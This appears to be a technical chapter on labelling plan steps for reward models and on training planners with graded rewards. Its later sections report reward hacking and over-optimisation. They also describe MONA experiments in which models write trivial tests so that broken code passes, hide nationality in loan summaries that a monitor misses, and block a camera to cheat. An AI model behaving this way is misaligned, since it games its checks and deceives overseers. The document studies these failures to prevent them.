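Reward models are worse at judging task breakdowns than other steps, probably in part because few of their training examples include one. To train a better reviewer, a developer needs many plans with a label on each step. People can write these labels, or software can derive them from attempts to finish the task, from a formal model, or from records of how agents did on subtasks. Labels from different sources measure different things, which is easy to forget because they are usually all numbers between 0 and 1.

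| Source | What a label measures | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whether a step looks correct and useful to a careful reader | Labellers who understand the task |
| Rollouts | How often a particular executor succeeds after the step | Attempts that can be repeated, and a test of the result |
| A planning program | Whether the step belongs to a best plan | A complete formal model |
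| Executed subtasks | How well a particular agent does a particular subtask | Graded records of agents' work |

### Good, neutral and bad steps

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains human labels for the steps in about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They saw no reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one path, but they did know the final answer, whereas people who label plans have none to help them.

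The instructions also covered steps that merely set a direction. A labeller could give such a step the top mark if a smart person might reasonably try it, even if it later turned out to be wrong. Only an immediately obvious dead end counted as bad. *VersaPRM* (2025), which labels steps in fields outside mathematics, has nearly the same rule. So a good label on "first find the bottleneck" would mean that the idea was sensible, but the factory's orders might still go out late.

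Labellers didn't always give a good plan the top mark. One problem in PRM800K asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The plan for the whole solution is to split both numbers into prime factors and look for the ones they share. This works, but the labeller marked it neutral. According to the instructions, the line between the top two marks can be a matter of judgement.

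Many developers count neutral labels as positive, which loses little when a model only has to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues had their reward model pick from 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time when neutral counted as positive and 77.4% when neutral counted as negative.

Merging labels loses more information for plans. The middle label in *VersaPRM* explicitly includes steps that are correct but unnecessary. Retyping Monday's appointments at the clinic would get that label, but after merging, a model would learn that retyping is as good as freezing bookings.

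*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, by Pisano and Navigli, compares two reward models trained on PRM800K, and the results suggest that the distinction matters. On planning problems, the model trained on merged labels found the first mistake in 0.8% of flawed solutions, while the model trained on all three labels found it in 39.7%. But the second model also learned to predict a graded score instead of choosing between two classes, so merging may explain only part of the difference.

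A missing step has no text to label, so labellers following PRM800K's instructions mark the last line as bad instead. Suppose someone solving x² + x = 0 writes that if x isn't 0, we can divide by x and get x = −1, and then gives −1 as the answer. Every line before the answer is true, but the answer omits x = 0, so the labeller marks it as bad. A developer could do the same with plans by adding a closing line such as "the new system now holds every current appointment" and asking people to judge it. Anyone who noticed the missing booking freeze could then mark that line as bad.

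Labels of usefulness are also less consistent than labels of correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by searching documents. One language model labelled the system's steps and a frontier model checked a sample. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, where the models had to judge whether a step added anything useful. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample. Still, most steps in a plan resemble these reasoning steps more than answers.

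### Steps after the first mistake

Suppose the clinic's plan is "freeze bookings, export, wipe the old system, import, check the import". The third step is the mistake, because it wipes the old system before anyone has checked the import. It is unclear how to label the fourth step, because importing the file is the right thing to do at that point, but the plan has already taken an unacceptable risk. Two careful labellers could disagree about it without either being wrong.

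Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by ending each labelling task at the first negative step. This also kept the work manageable, since deciding whether a whole solution is correct takes about as much effort as finding its first mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the cruder practice of marking every step after the first mistake as incorrect, which would teach a model that the import is a bad step.

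Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is everything up to a certain point. Its label y is 1 if it contains a mistake and 0 if it doesn't, so

y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps).

The clinic's five prefixes get the labels 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The fourth label is now well defined because it applies to the plan so far, not to importing itself.

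Prefix labels also allow training on final results alone, because a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is. The model estimates the probability that each prefix contains a mistake, and training combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution. Jia and colleagues use a weighted average in which a prefix with probability p has a weight proportional to e^(p/α). For example, with α = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the prediction is about 0.66, compared with a plain average of 0.45. Prefixes with higher probabilities count more, but the others keep some weight, so the model has to learn to score them too. Jia and colleagues had earlier tried taking the highest probability, but the model learned to score only the complete solution and gave every earlier prefix a meaningless score.

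The rule that a faulty prefix stays faulty suits mathematical proofs better than plans. If the clinic exports its appointments early but copies across the late changes on Sunday night, the early export looks like a mistake until the last step corrects it. For plans, it may be better to ask after each prefix whether the goal can still be reached. Wiping the only copy of the appointments would then count as a mistake, but the early export wouldn't.

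### Rollout labels

A rollout is one attempt to finish the task from a given step onward, and a developer can use rollouts to estimate whether the goal is still within reach. If an executor makes N attempts and K succeed, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft label, K/N, from a hard label, which is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

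If 3 of 8 attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.375. Its standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8), or about 0.17, and a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 14% to 69%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 94 attempts for this one step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends training on the count, three successes out of eight, because a model trained on 0.375 as if it were exact may fit noise.

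Hard labels can count a step as correct even when the executor is unlikely to succeed after it. If the executor has a 5% chance of succeeding after a step, at least one of eight attempts will succeed about 34% of the time, and the step will count as correct. In an example from *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), six of nine steps counted as correct although each scored 0.0625, the score one success in 16 attempts would give.

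More attempts would reduce the noise but wouldn't change what the label measures. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a model trained on rollout labels learns the executor's chance of reaching the right answer, which may not reflect whether the step is correct. An executor can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on different labels. The table shows how well each model found the first error in a solution, as an F1 score on ProcessBench, and how often the solution it chose from eight had the right answer.

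| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error | Choosing from eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them. They gave no advantage in choosing solutions, where taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the models. Finding errors is the more relevant test here, because an overseer wants to know what is wrong with a plan. But the human labels covered different solutions from the other labels, which may explain some of their lead.

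#### How the executor affects the label

A bad plan can succeed if the executor is strong. For example, an experienced technician who is given the clinic's four-step plan might freeze bookings without being told to, and the plan would get a high label. A weak executor can also make a good plan fail by importing the wrong file.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, measured how much this matters by using a small and a larger model in each role. These are the shares of questions about financial documents that each pair got right:

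| | Small executor | Larger executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Larger planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

Rollout labels from these tasks would mostly measure the executor. On tasks with medical records, the planner mattered more, with a larger planner improving performance by 29 percentage points and a larger executor by only 3. A developer therefore has to try different executors to know how much a rollout label reflects the plan.

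*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) proposes labelling a step by how much it changes the executor's success rate. A step that raises the rate from 0.20 to 0.40 is better than one that lowers it from 0.70 to 0.65, even though the rate after the second step is higher. This change is the difference A = Q − V from the first section, and using it as the label stops a step from getting credit for the good work before it. But if the executor always succeeds or always fails, its success rate never changes, so every step scores zero.

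A small calculation shows why an executor of moderate ability is the most useful. Suppose an executor succeeds 40% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one. We can make it stronger by giving it several tries and counting the result as a success if any try succeeds. With K independent tries, a success rate of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Tries | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
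|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 4 | 87% | 34% | 53 points |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 96% | 4 points |

Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. The best labels for improving a model came from giving it more than one try, but not too many. They also found that executors weaker than the model being improved could provide useful labels.

Some developers use the change in success rate to produce yes-or-no labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a step gets a positive label if its success rate is high enough relative to the rate before it. When people checked 450 step labels for this task, they changed 46, or about 10%. They could already see the labels, so people labelling from scratch might have disagreed more often. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*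 (2025) keeps two labels for each step, one from a language model that judges whether the step is correct and one from rollouts. This seems useful for plans, because a step can be correctly stated and still unlikely to work.

All of these methods assume that someone can repeat the task and test the result. The clinic can't move its appointments eight times, so it would need a simulation in which patients keep booking over the weekend. Even with a simulation, a test that only compares the new system with the export file could give the plan without the freeze a perfect label.

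### Labels from a planning program

With a complete formal model of the task, a planning program can compute exact labels. Pisano and Navigli produced 984,974 labelled steps this way from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, such as running a lift or rearranging blocks. At each point in a problem, their program tries several random actions, some of which can't be carried out. It labels each action and translates it into English, then takes a step along an optimal plan and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

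There are five possible labels. The examples assume that the clinic has just frozen bookings and that the model tracks whether the export file is up to date.

| Label | Meaning | Possible next step at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not executable, because a precondition doesn't hold | Import the file, which doesn't exist yet |
| 0.25 | Dead end, after which nobody can reach the goal | Wipe the old system |
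| 0.5 | Backtracking, because the best plan from there returns to an earlier state | Reopen bookings |
| 0.75 | Executable, but not part of any optimal plan | Print a list that the goal doesn't require |
| 1 | Part of at least one optimal plan | Export the appointments |

The program always continues along an optimal plan, so every bad action it labels is a first mistake. This avoids the problem of labelling the steps after a mistake, but it also leaves the reviewer's training data with no examples of a plan recovering from an error.

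Pisano and Navigli gave Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward model that approved many faulty steps in the previous section, further training on this data. Its F1 scores changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New problems from the domains used in training | 44.0 | 92.1 |
| A domain left out of the training | 17.3 | 90.3 |
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic | 28.2 | 31.8 |

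On the unseen domain, the original model accepted every correct solution but found the first mistake in only 9.5% of the flawed ones. After training, it found 83.1% of these mistakes and still accepted 98.9% of the correct solutions. This is strong evidence that a reward model can learn to check preconditions in a kind of problem it hasn't seen. But the same program generated both the training problems and the unseen ones, in the same stiff template language and with every rule stated. The small improvement in the sciences probably better indicates how much the training would help with plans in ordinary prose.

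Dead ends are rare in the data because in several domains the goal can still be reached after almost any action. The dataset also leaves out problems that need very long plans. An overseer may therefore get less help with irreversible mistakes, such as wiping the old system, than you would expect from the overall scores.

The labels are exact only with respect to the formal model. In the simple model of the clinic from the section on formal checking, the shortest plan is "export, import, check", so a planning program using that model would label the freeze 0.75 and an immediate export 1. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to score the plan that loses Saturday's booking higher. Labelling also requires a more complete formal model than checking a single plan does. The program has to rule out every possible continuation before it labels a step a dead end, so if the formal model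 is missing one action, the program can mislabel a good step as a dead end.

### Labels from subtasks that agents have tried

Li, Xie and colleagues get their labels by having agents attempt subtasks. In their system, *Agent-Oriented Planning*, a planner divides each training question into subtasks and sends each subtask to half the available agents. A language model grades the responses for correctness, relevance and completeness. A small reward model then learns to predict the grade from the subtask and the agent's description, without seeing a response.

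When a new plan arrives, the predicted grade for each subtask determines what happens to it. If the grade is high, the assignment stands. If it is low, the system uses the reward model to find a more suitable agent, and if every agent scores very low, the planner rewrites the subtask. If the grade is in between, the system compares the subtask with others that the agents have already solved. If it finds a similar one, the agent can probably do the work but needs a clearer description. If it doesn't, the planner splits the subtask.

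The reward model scores one subtask at a time, so it can't detect that another is missing. The system therefore also uses a detector, a language model prompted to list the main elements of the user's question and check that the subtasks cover each one. The detector also looks for subtasks that overlap or contribute nothing. In early trials, over 15% of breakdowns had omissions or redundant parts, even though the planner had instructions to avoid both.

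The test consisted of 292 questions that require looking up facts and doing calculations.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.7% |
| Without the record of solved subtasks | 41.1% |
| Without the reward model | 38.7% |
| Without the detector | 36.6% |
| Planner and agents only | 30.0% |

Removing the detector led to about 21 fewer correct answers and removing the reward model led to about 15 fewer, so it isn't certain that the detector matters more. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and agents running on newer models would probably fail at fewer subtasks. When people, rather than a language model, graded the training responses, accuracy rose to 46.9%. That is only about nine more correct answers, but we would expect a rise if the automatic grades contained mistakes.

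The labels are about particular agents, which helps an overseer who wants to know whether the receptionist can convert a file, rather than how difficult that is for people in general. But the labels go out of date when the agents change, and a reward model that relies on descriptions will overestimate an agent that is worse than its description.

### Judges that revise plans before execution

The detector needs no training labels, and several recent systems rely entirely on such prompted judges. The judge criticises a plan and the planner revises it, until the judge finds no more problems or they reach a limit. The corrected plans can then serve as training data.

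*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre et al., 2025) tested such a loop on 100 records of people doing household tasks in a simulator. The judge marked actions to remove and pointed out missing ones. In a single pass, the four language models used as judges found 68% to 80% of the faults that human annotators had marked, and 85% to 100% of their objections were right. A set of fixed rules found 22% of the faults.

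With repeated rounds, Gemini 2.5 improved from 74% to between 84% and 89%, depending on the planner. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% in one pass and did not improve with more rounds. Within three rounds, 96.5% of the sequences stopped changing, but this shows only that the judge had no further objections. Some of the judges' mistakes came from not keeping track of the situation. For example, when someone setting a table picked up a second plate, a judge called it a pointless repetition of the first.

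These sequences were records of what people had done, including their mistakes, so many of the faults were probably easier to spot than those in a carefully written plan. The results also combine needless and missing actions, and the judges may have been much better at finding one kind than the other.

Jiang and colleagues measured whether a judge improves the final result. Their judge, which they call a verifier, checks that a plan is complete, that the executor can carry it out, and that the dependencies between its steps are correct. The planner can revise the plan up to twice. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks completed, with the same executor throughout.

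| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

The best result came from pairing the weaker planner with the stronger verifier. When the weaker model checked the stronger one's plans, performance fell, presumably because the planner changed good plans in response to bad objections. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth having only if it could plan better than the planner. This rule is a little too strict, since GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points by checking its own plans, but it is a sensible warning against using a cheap model to review an expensive one.

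They also told the verifier to approve a plan unless it found a concrete defect, because language models tend to raise too many false objections. Without that instruction, a judge can end up rejecting every plan. In a small pilot in *VReAct* (2026), the judge rejected all five plans it saw, and the agent went ahead without a plan each time. The rejections may have helped, because only 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 that didn't. But a judge that rejects everything doesn't separate good plans from bad ones, so its verdicts would be useless as training labels.

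### Choosing labels without a formal model

People are the best source of labels when a plan depends on requirements that nobody has written down, such as the clinic's rule that no booking may get lost. Their labels will be most useful if the reviewers do different parts of the planned work, stop labeling at the first mistake, and mark neutral steps separately from good ones. Human labels are much less useful for plans whose success is uncertain. The experts who scored research ideas could hardly predict which would work, and a model trained on such scores would learn to predict what impresses experts.

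Rollouts are better when an agent can safely repeat the task and a program can test everything that matters about the result. Some coding tasks nearly meet these conditions. The developer should use executors about as capable as the one that will do the real work, and try a second executor on a sample to see how much the labels change. Labels that change a lot are poor labels for the plan, although they can still help to choose an executor.

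Graded records of subtasks are worth collecting wherever agents do similar work every day, because the agents already produce most of the data. The records can be used to train a reviewer to spot subtasks that nobody available can do. A clinic that changes its software once in ten years has no such records, but its supplier may have them if its technicians have done the same conversion for dozens of clinics.

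Planner-computed labels from other domains can still give the reviewer practice in checking preconditions, though the gain of 3.6 points in the sciences suggests that they should only supplement other data. A prompted judge is the easiest source to set up and can label any plan, but its labels reflect its blind spots, so a reviewer trained on them will probably be bad at noticing missing steps.

Developers can also combine sources of labels. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge placed its first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Agreement is reassuring only if the two sources tend to make different mistakes. If the judge misses weekend bookings and the simulation doesn't include any, both would label the clinic's plan as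 fine.

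## Training a planner on judgements of its plans

A reviewer that misses weekend bookings does limited harm if it only sorts plans that others have written, because the faulty plans it lets through don't become more common. They can become more common when a developer uses the reviewer's score as a reward to train the planner. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A planner trained this way gets better at whatever raises its score, including writing plans whose faults the reviewer doesn't notice. Earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want is called reward hacking.

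Several of the studies below use a training method called GRPO. The planner writes a group of plans for the same goal, and the method turns each plan's reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a planner writes eight equally good plans for the clinic, and the grader gives 0.6 to the four that contain extra detail and 0.5 to the other four. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. When the plans in a group are otherwise alike, a slight bias in the grader can therefore change the planner as much as a large difference in quality would.

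### Rubrics taken from published papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write research plans. Testing every plan by experiment during training would be too slow and expensive, so the paper uses rubrics, which are lists of separately graded requirements for a particular goal.

The rubrics came from finished research. A language model read each paper and wrote up to three versions of its goal, each with 15 requirements for a good plan and a reference solution. A second model cut each list to ten requirements and picked the best version. The machine learning set has 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper.

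One goal is to automatically improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its rubric repeats requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The rest covers things the goal doesn't mention, such as trying a wide range of uses and deciding when to stop revising. An advantage of basing rubrics on finished projects is that their authors had to deal with requirements that people leave out when they state a goal. A rubric based on another clinic's change of software might well require that no booking gets lost.

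Training then works like this:

1. The planner, Qwen-3-30B, writes a plan without seeing the rubric. It can reason at any length first, but the plan itself must fit in 750 words.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, as it was before training, acts as the grader. It gets the plan, the rubric and the reference solution, and starts by listing the plan's weaknesses, because otherwise it tends to be too lenient.
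3. For each rubric item, the grader names any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates. The guidelines cover matters such as vague instructions, overlooked flaws and needless cost.
4. An item counts as satisfied only if the grader names no violation. The reward is the share of satisfied items, minus 1 if the plan is too long.

A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is 751 words long. The grader can be useful even though it is no more capable than the untrained planner, because checking a plan against a list is easier than thinking of everything on the list.

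Both the rubrics and the guidelines seem to matter. In tests with a smaller planner, Goel and colleagues had Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model, grade the plans:

| Plans | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% |
| After imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Trained with the rubrics but not the guidelines | 19.8% |
| Trained with the guidelines but not the rubrics | 20.9% |
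| Trained with both | 29.7% |
| The reference solutions themselves | 24.1% |

In the last row, a small model's plans oddly outscored summaries of completed, published research. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the summaries leaving out important details. That explanation is fair, but it also means the score depends heavily on how much detail a text contains.

### What the experts preferred

In the main test, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen-3-30B for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal.

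| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The experts clearly preferred the trained model overall. When all three agreed, they chose it 31 times and the untrained model twice. But the improvement was moderate, with the average score rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

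The low feasibility score probably results from how the reward works. The guideline on cost applies to the part of a plan that addresses a rubric item, so a step that serves no item may not be checked for cost at all. The length limit doesn't restrict how much work a plan requires, since a six-word step such as "Repeat everything on ten more datasets" could take a month.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% figure for better results is a forecast by experts. In the study that paid researchers to carry out ideas, the AI's ideas lost their lead after the ideas had been carried out.

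Goel and colleagues used only a jury of three language models to judge plans for medical papers and for preprints from other sciences. On the machine learning plans, the jury's majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. If the jury and the experts each preferred the trained model 70% of the time, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with 58% by chance. A jury like this can detect an average difference over hundreds of plans, but its verdict on any single plan is weak evidence.

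The jury's rubric scores rose in both of the other fields. But when the same three models simply said which plan they preferred, they disagreed:

| Field | GPT-5 preferred the trained model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints from several sciences | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Claude preferred the untrained model's plans to the trained model's about 70% of the time, even though Goel and colleagues had used Claude's rubric grades to decide when to stop training. Training can evidently improve a planner's rubric grades while making the same judge less likely to prefer its plans.

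### When the training grader's scores stop being reliable

During training, Goel and colleagues also had Claude grade the plans, without using its grades as rewards. At first, Claude's scores rose along with the training grader's. After about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. This is over-optimisation, where further training raises the score but not the quality it is supposed to measure.

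The results for each guideline are more informative than the totals. At the start, the most common fault was a lack of specific detail, and training fixed much of that. After about step 140, the plans kept improving on this point according to the training grader, but not according to Claude. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the training grader, the weaker of the two, to overrate them. On cost and effort, the training grader judged that the plans were becoming more efficient, while Claude judged that they were becoming less so.

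The main tests used the planner from step 100, so the experts saw plans from before the overall scores diverged. Feasibility had already declined by then, so stopping training when the total score peaks can still leave plans worse in some respects.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, which limits how far it can drift towards plans that exploit the grader. Goel and colleagues left it out because Claude scored the smaller planner higher without it (29.7% versus 23.3%). They looked through the plans and found no noticeable reward hacking, but reading through some plans is a fairly weak check because padding can easily be mistaken for thoroughness.

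### Rubrics that repeat the question

A planner can also earn rubric points by restating the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check which rubric items could be inferred from the question alone, and found that 31.3% could in Goel and colleagues' machine learning set and 34.1% in their preprint set. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues wrote the question from a paper's goal and background, and the rubric mainly from its method and experiments. Only 3.7% of their training items could be inferred from the question.

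Some overlap is reasonable, because a good plan has to meet the requirements its reader stated. Removing it may also penalise different but equally good approaches, because rubric items taken from a paper's method favour plans that resemble that method. GPT-5.1 scored 61.7 on Goel and colleagues' machine learning goals but only 36.6 on *PaperGym*'s test of proposed methods. The second test may be harder, but some of the difference could come from rubrics marking down sensible plans that differ from the papers' methods.

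Training on these rubrics raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score across five sets of questions from 33.7 to 38.6. In the first stage, a copy of the model that could see the rubric served as a teacher for the version that couldn't. In the second, the rubric supplied the reward. Each stage alone added only about two points.

Language models did all the grading here too. Wang and colleagues report that the small model's verdicts on rubric items matched a much larger model's nearly 80% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two graders who each fail 80% of items at random would agree 68% of the time.

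### Testing the trained planner's plans by carrying them out

Some plans are easy enough to carry out that a trainer can test them directly. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) instead trains a planner with a reward that depends only on the plan, not on the finished product. The planner is for research reports that rely on web searches, and its plan is a graph in which searches feed intermediate summaries, which feed the final answer. An invalid graph gets a reward of zero. The reward for a valid graph combines how well the plan matches a rubric, how relevant and varied the searches are, and how the parts of the graph connect.

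Hussain and colleagues then gave plans from four planners to the same executor, GPT-4.1, and compared the reports on three sets of questions.

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated example plans only | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Then trained on the final report | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Then trained on the plan itself | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted to plan | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

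Because the executor was the same throughout, the differences must come from the plans. Training with a reward for the plan worked better than training with a reward for the final report, which can't distinguish a poor plan from poor execution. These results are better evidence than any preference between unexecuted plans, although the tests scored the reports with rubrics or model judges, much as the training did.

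A planner could still raise its reward by adding searches that have nothing to do with the question. One term of the reward is 1 − 1/k for k searches, so going from two searches to ten raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, even if the extra searches find nothing useful. Another term rewards searches for differing from each other, and an off-topic search differs from all the rest. The relevance term uses only the best match for each rubric item, so an off-topic search doesn't lower it. The results suggest that this did little harm here, but longer training might make the problem worse. Hussain and colleagues also warn that their matching can give too much credit to text that resembles a rubric item but is incomplete.

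When carrying out every plan takes too many resources, a developer can reward plans for their predicted results instead. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that proposes experiments for improving language models. A frozen model, given records of real experiments, predicts how much improvement each proposal would bring. The reward also depends on whether the proposal is valid, novel and different from the others.

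This avoids running the experiments, but the planner can exploit the predictor's errors. Suppose eight proposals would each gain one point, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest prediction will average about 2.4 points. Random errors largely cancel out over many rounds of training, but if the predictor consistently overrates one kind of proposal, the planner will learn to produce more of that kind.

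### MONA

Rewards from real results cause a different problem when an agent both plans and acts, because an early action can affect how someone judges a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct but not on how much they cover, and the reward for the program depends on whether it passes them.

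After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. Its program then returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the program passed them all, but it couldn't sort.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its own reward plus all the later rewards it leads to:

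rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

(Developers often give less weight to later rewards.) MONA keeps only the first term and adds an overseer's approval:

rₜ + approvalₜ.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to take actions that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

With MONA, the model in the programming example wrote a program that sorted the list. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests. Under MONA, trivial tests earned nothing extra for making the next step easier, so training gave the model no incentive to prefer them, even if the overseer didn't notice that they were trivial.

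In a simulated loan office, a model learned the subtler trick of encoding an applicant's nationality in a summary that didn't mention it. The model first summarised each application, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, the average stayed near 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the decision.

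At the clinic, an agent might write the test for a successful import before doing the import. Ordinary training would favour the test "the new system holds everything in the export file", because it is easy to pass. MONA would remove that incentive, but the agent could still write this weak test if the manager thought it looked fine.

#### What MONA costs

MONA's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, the agent does as well as possible. If the approval reflects how well a particular expert could continue from each point, the agent does at least as well as that expert. But the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. An overseer would have disapproved of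 it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

One experiment tested the effect of poor foresight by adding noise to the approval given to an agent in a small grid world. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for double the reward. As the approval became noisier, the agent did the task properly less often. Letting it look a few steps ahead compensated for the noise, but letting it look too far ahead led it to cheat again. Even with a lot of noise, there was a distance at which the agent did the task well without cheating, but outside a grid world a developer wouldn't know what that distance is.

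In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the perfect approval with a trained model's estimates. The new approval was the model's predicted chance of proper behaviour minus its predicted chance of cheating. The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task properly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
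| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row shows the best run with learned approval, but its result is hard to interpret. The runs with learned approval had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails to cheat. Longer training might produce a useful agent or one that cheats.

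MONA's protection can fail if an overseer who doubts their own foresight bases approval on trial runs. In the loan office experiment, Farquhar and colleagues set the approval for each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would respond to nationality. Rollout labels are therefore a poor source of approval for MONA, even if they are useful for training a reviewer.

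#### Whole plans as single steps

MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that fits within a single step. In the programming example, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

This limits how much MONA can help a planner like the one Goel and colleagues trained. That planner writes a whole plan and gets one score from a grader that tries to judge whether the plan would work. Later events don't affect its reward, so its training already has MONA's structure, with the whole plan as the only step. If the planner pads a plan with impressive detail to raise its score, it does so within that step, and only a better grader can stop it. MONA becomes useful when the same agent also carries out the plan and can influence how others judge the results.

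### Process rewards that didn't help

Scoring each step separately doesn't always produce a better grader. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) trained models to draw conclusions from a list of facts and to answer "Unknown" when the facts weren't enough. Half of the questions had no answer. On one of the two sets of problems, GRPO with rewards for final answers taught all three models to say "Unknown" every time, so they scored exactly 50%.

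Liu and colleagues then tried many kinds of process reward. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers, and varied the weights of steps and final answers. The step scores came from language-model judges, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful signal for any model on either set of problems. Even a plausible reward for one kind of problem was very different from the reward needed for the other.

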